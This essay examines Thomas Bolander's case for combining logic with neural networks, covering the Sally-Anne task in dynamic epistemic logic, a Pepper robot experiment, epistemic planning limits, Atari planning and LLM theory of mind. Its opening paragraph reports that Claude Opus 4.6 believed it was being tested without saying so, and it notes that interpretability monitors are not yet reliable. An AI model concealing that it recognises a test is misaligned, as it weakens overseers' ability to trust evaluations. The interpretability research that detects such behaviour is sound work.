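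When Anthropic used this method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers supported these findings with independent methods, which matters because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true explanations. In Bolander's terms this is "explainability of", even though the result is in ordinary language, and it can reveal things a model leaves out of its own account.

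Such tools are becoming more important because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to aim for a full understanding of networks, but this has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on safety research that could be useful within 6 to 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on it, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

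Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts in the same neurons. In the last layer of one well-known image model, researchers found almost no neurons they could interpret. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata presents his view as a working hypothesis. If it is right, neural networks are not "naturally opaque", though a decision that depends on millions of readable neurons could still be as hard to follow as Deep Blue's search.

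## How he would join logic and neural networks

Bolander's talks contain two designs for combining neural networks with logic. In the first, networks handle perception and people write the logic used for reasoning. His slides from September 2019 describe a social robot in which networks recognise objects, track people's bodies and turn speech into text, while symbolic methods handle planning, logical reasoning and perspective-taking. In the second, more ambitious design, learning itself produces rules and explicit models that people can inspect, understand and change. Bolander called this approach the "best current bet" in May 2018. His group has built a system of each kind.

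### Modelling what other people believe

Bolander uses the three boxes again to introduce the logic, but now a robot can see only the letter on the top box, C. It can't tell whether A is on B or B is on A, so it stores both possibilities as "possible worlds". A second robot can see only the letter on the middle box. If the first robot has to stack the boxes in alphabetical order, it can work out from its model that the second robot knows the answer, and start by asking it.

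In that example the robot is uncertain, but someone can also be wrong. Psychologists test whether children understand this with the Sally-Anne task. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne then moves the marble to a box. When asked where Sally believes the marble is, children under four generally give the wrong answer, "in the box". Bolander (2014) solves the task with dynamic epistemic logic in *Seeing is Believing*.

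Start when Sally has just left. There is one world, w, in which the marble is in the basket. Arrows show what each person considers possible, and at this point both Sally's arrow and Anne's lead from w back to w. Anne's action has a model of its own, with two events:

    e (the actual event):  the marble goes from the basket to the box
    f:                     nothing happens

    Anne's arrows:         e → e,  f → f
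    Sally's arrows:        e → f,  f → f

Sally's arrow from e to f means that while Anne moves the marble, Sally thinks nothing is happening. To update the model, one pairs each world with each event that could happen in it. A person has an arrow from one pair to another if they have an arrow between the two worlds and an arrow between the two events. The result is:

    (w, e), the actual world:  the marble is in the box
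    (w, f):                    the marble is in the basket

    Anne's arrows:             (w, e) → (w, e),  (w, f) → (w, f)
    Sally's arrows:            (w, e) → (w, f),  (w, f) → (w, f)

A person believes whatever is true in every world that their arrows lead to from the actual one. Sally's only arrow from (w, e) leads to (w, f), so she believes the marble is in the basket. The same rule covers beliefs about beliefs. Following Anne's arrow from (w, e) and then Sally's also leads to (w, f), so Anne believes that Sally believes the marble is in the basket.

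Bolander points out that the arrow from e to f in this first version builds Sally's absence into Anne's action, so Sally would end up with a false belief even if she stayed and watched. He fixes this by making the arrow depend on whether Sally can see Anne at that moment. A robot then has to keep track of who sees whom, and can use the same description of the action whether Sally stays or leaves.

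### The task on a robot

Dissing and Bolander (2020), in *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, put this logic on Pepper, a humanoid robot. Two people stood behind a table with three coloured cubes and three boxes with lids, while two cameras next to the robot filmed them. If someone picked up a cube and it disappeared at the opening of a box, the software recorded that they had put it in that box. It then used the logic to update its model of everyone's beliefs.

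Fifty people who didn't know the robot took part in 25 experiments, and the robot identified their false beliefs correctly in all 25. But in most of the experiments, the participants had to repeat at least one action because the robot had missed it. Usually they had moved a cube so fast that the camera image blurred. The perfect score therefore reflects how the logic performs when its input is correct, and the logic provably works for these kinds of action. Perception did much worse, even though every cube and box carried a printed marker to make it easy to recognise.

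The robot also passed a harder task that the researchers had designed on paper and then acted out in front of it. The task starts with the red cube in box 1 and A, B and C in the room.

1. A leaves.
2. B moves the cube to box 2 and leaves.
3. C moves it back to box 1.
4. A returns, moves it to box 2 and leaves again.

A and B now both correctly believe the cube is in box 2, but each falsely believes the other thinks it is in box 1. Nobody had programmed the robot for this story. Each update can double the number of worlds, so ten updates could turn one world into 1,024, but the robot's final model needed only four.

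The biggest problem with this design is that if the network misreads the scene, the logic reasons correctly from a false premise, as a satnav does with an outdated map. If the robot misses Anne moving the marble, it will say that the marble is in the basket, which is wrong, and that Sally believes it is there, which is right only by luck. If it misses Sally leaving the room instead, it will conclude that she knows the marble is in the box. In the experiments, a person noticed the missed actions and asked for them to be repeated, but a robot in someone's home would usually not have that help.

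Dissing and Bolander say perception is the only possible source of failure in these tasks. Their model also treats the robot as all-knowing, so the robot cannot represent that it might be mistaken. They suggest a richer logic that would let it hold false beliefs and recover from them. The current design does let an engineer look through the list of recorded actions and see which one was missing. That helps to fix the robot afterwards but doesn't prevent the first mistake.

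### Limits on planning

Working out what people believe after a known series of events is easier than planning how to change their beliefs. Suppose two people should both learn a secret without either knowing that the other knows it. The solution is to tell each of them privately. A planner has to find such solutions by itself. In 2013, Aucher and Bolander proved in *Undecidability in Epistemic Planning* that no algorithm can always determine whether a planning problem of this kind has a solution, even with only two agents and actions that change only beliefs.

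Planning is difficult because people can have beliefs about beliefs about beliefs, without limit, so the models can keep growing. Aucher and Bolander store numbers as chains of worlds and use actions that make a chain one world longer or shorter. This is enough to imitate any computer program, and they set up the planning problem so that it has a solution exactly when the program stops. No method can determine for every program whether it will stop. A planner that tries all plans in order of length will find a plan if there is one, but if there isn't, it may search forever.

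Some restricted versions are solvable. According to Bolander's *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017), it is enough to let the conditions for an action mention only physical facts and not beliefs, though the known upper limit on computing time is still enormous. Many of the more manageable versions also exclude actions that make agents less certain, which are needed to model most false-belief tasks. *DEL-based Epistemic Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* nevertheless describes how his group ran an epistemic planner on a robot that works with people. But these results weaken his general claim that symbolic AI is predictable, because nobody can guarantee that such a planner will ever give an answer, even though anyone can read its rules.

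### Learning symbols from raw data

The second design would remove the need to write the symbols by hand. Dittadi, Drachmann and Bolander (2020), in *Planning from Pixels in Atari with Learned Symbolic Representations*, tried it on 55 Atari video games. For each game, they collected 15,000 screenshots and used most of them to train a neural network with two halves. The first half turns a screenshot into 4,500 yes/no values. The second is trained to redraw the screenshot from those values alone, so the values have to preserve most of what is on the screen.

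A planner then uses these values as its symbols. It tries random sequences of moves in a simulator of the game and abandons a sequence when it reaches a screen that shows nothing new. In the simplest case, a screen shows something new if one of its values is "yes" and that value has not been "yes" before at the same depth of the search or a shallower one. After half a second, the planner makes the move with the highest expected reward and starts again.

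The researchers compared this with the same kind of planner using about 20.6 million features that people had designed. These are some of the average scores:

| Game | Professional human player | Designed features | Learned features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 15,693 | 15,115 | 17,929.8 |
| Space Invaders | 1,652 | 1,149 | 2,574 |
| Breakout | 31.8 | 86.2 | 45.7 |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 2 | 5.3 |
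| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,367 | 100 | 0 |

The planner with learned features beat the human player in 25 games, compared with 22 for the planner with designed features. It had the best score of the three planners in 39 of the 55 games. Dittadi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with people is loose, because the human player couldn't try out moves in a simulator first.

These scores show that the learned symbols are useful to a planner, but not that they mean anything to a person. The 4,500 values form a 15 by 15 grid, with 20 values in each cell, so a reader can tell roughly which part of the screen a value describes. But the values have no names, and the training rewards accurate redrawing whether or not a value matches something like "ball" or "ladder". Each value also describes a single still image, so none can represent the ball moving left. One could investigate what a value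 represents by switching it on and off and seeing what changes in the redrawn picture, but the study tests only how well the planner plays.

The system also has no readable rules like the action schema for the boxes, because the simulator supplies the result of each move. It therefore falls well short of the explicit models that Bolander asked for in 2018. Newer networks may get closer, since they have learned from human language and can give symbols ordinary names. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, cite a 2024 project that uses models trained on pictures and text to build symbolic models of the world.

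Bolander's 2019 paper gives two better-known examples of combining the approaches, both from Google DeepMind. One, DeepMind's 2015 Atari player, is a doubtful example. It used a network to estimate from the screen how good each possible move was, and usually chose the best one. It had no explicit search and no model for predicting what a move would lead to. A year after Bolander's paper, Dittadi and colleagues, including Bolander, listed it as "model-free". AlphaGo, which reached world-class level at Go, is a much better example. Its networks suggested promising moves and judged positions, while a search program looked ahead using the exact rules of the game. A bad suggestion from the networks could lose AlphaGo the game, but the search would still apply the rules correctly.

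### Theory of mind in language models

Bolander wrote in 2019 that theory of mind had not emerged from neural networks as they grew larger. He concluded that people would have to program machines specifically to think logically, plan and reason about others. His observation was reasonable the year GPT-2 came out, but his conclusion has not held up.

GPT-4 and other language models have solved false-belief tasks without anyone giving them a logic of belief. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Michal Kosinski in which GPT-4 solved about as many of these tasks as six-year-old children. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks so that the model couldn't have memorised them. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports that GPT-4 and other models did better than children aged 7 to 10 on simple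 false-belief tasks, but were less accurate on beliefs about beliefs.

It is less clear how robust the ability is. In one classic task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and expects chocolate. Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 often gave the same answer as before. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, though, so its mistakes are weak evidence about current models. Size also seems to help. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), Trott and colleagues tested 41 open models and found that larger ones were more sensitive to what the characters in a story knew.

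*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), which reports the 41-model result, still calls it contested whether language models have theory of mind. It cites one group that thinks the ability is inherently symbolic and that scale alone won't produce it, and another that objects that the tests assume a consistency models lack. But Bolander's claim was about what one has to program, so the models' scores count against it whatever one calls the ability behind them.

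Logic is still useful for testing this ability. *MindGames* (2023) tests language models using dynamic epistemic logic, the same logic Bolander's robot uses, and the logic can supply the correct answers. The robot's reasoning is provably correct but covers only people moving cubes and walking in and out of a room. A language model can discuss almost any social situation, but its answers are not guaranteed to be right.

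### Finding proofs and checking them

Mathematics is a harder test of Bolander's claim about logical thinking. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen discusses an AI-written proof from OpenAI. It concerns games in which two players answer a referee's questions without talking to each other, though they may share entangled quantum particles. If the players can't be certain of winning one game, the problem is to find how fast their chance of winning all n copies, played at once, falls as n grows. In 2016 Yuen proved that it falls at least at a polynomial rate, such as 1/√n, but he left open whether it falls exponentially, which is much faster. About a month before he wrote about OpenAI's proof, he tried GPT-5.5 on the problem without much progress. The new proof starts where his paper stopped and gets past the limits of his method, using techniques that he thinks specialists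 in other areas of mathematics probably know.

Reasoning does not seem to require explicit logic, at least in the sense of a reasoning program that people write by hand. OpenAI's model is a neural network that learned to write proofs through training on data. It may also have used other software, in which case symbolic tools helped to find the proof too.

Yuen presumes that the proof is correct, partly because there is supposedly a version for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. He still needs time to understand the proof, and he found OpenAI's document about the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque". A checker can give people a reason to trust a result before they understand it, and Bolander's emphasis on explanation leaves little room for this.

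Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended, so someone still has to read the statement, which is usually far less work than reading the whole proof. A language model that writes a Lean proof comes closer to Bolander's second design than the Atari system does, because a learned system produces something explicit that people can read, check and change.

### Whether learning alone is enough

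Belle and Marcus argue that neurosymbolic AI is the most promising way to get reliable reasoning, and perhaps the only one. They say neural networks need a lot of data, struggle in unfamiliar conditions and can produce answers that break known constraints. They also cite studies from 2022 and 2025 in which language models did badly at planning and at following procedures with many steps. The proof that Yuen discusses is evidence against the claim that such models can't carry out long chains of reasoning, but it doesn't address the point about guarantees.

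The best-known opposing argument is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first made progress by building in human knowledge, but general methods that could use more computing power later did better. His argument is a serious problem for Bolander's robot. Its designers had to define what counts as putting a cube in a box, and they would need more definitions for drawers, phone calls and whispered secrets. A language model can already discuss all of these without anyone defining them.

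But Sutton recommends two general methods, learning and search, and Bolander counts search as symbolic AI. Sutton argues against writing human knowledge into machines by hand, not against AlphaGo's search or checking the results.

Belle and Marcus define neurosymbolic AI so broadly that the dispute is partly about what the term means. They include language models that run code, as well as AlphaProof, in which a language model guides a search for proofs that Lean checks. By that definition, many of today's AI agents are already neurosymbolic. A supporter of Sutton's view could reply that the models learned to use these tools through general training.

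It matters more whether the logic is inside the network or in a separate program. Bolander called in 2019 for a "deep integration" of the two approaches, but Belle and Marcus concede that a network trained with logical constraints may not obey them afterwards. A separate checker such as Lean avoids this problem because it applies the same rules however the network found its proof, but it needs an exact statement of what counts as correct. Dissing and Bolander wrote such a statement for a small piece of helpful behaviour. When someone says they have come for a cube, the robot tells them where the cube is only if they have a false belief about its location.
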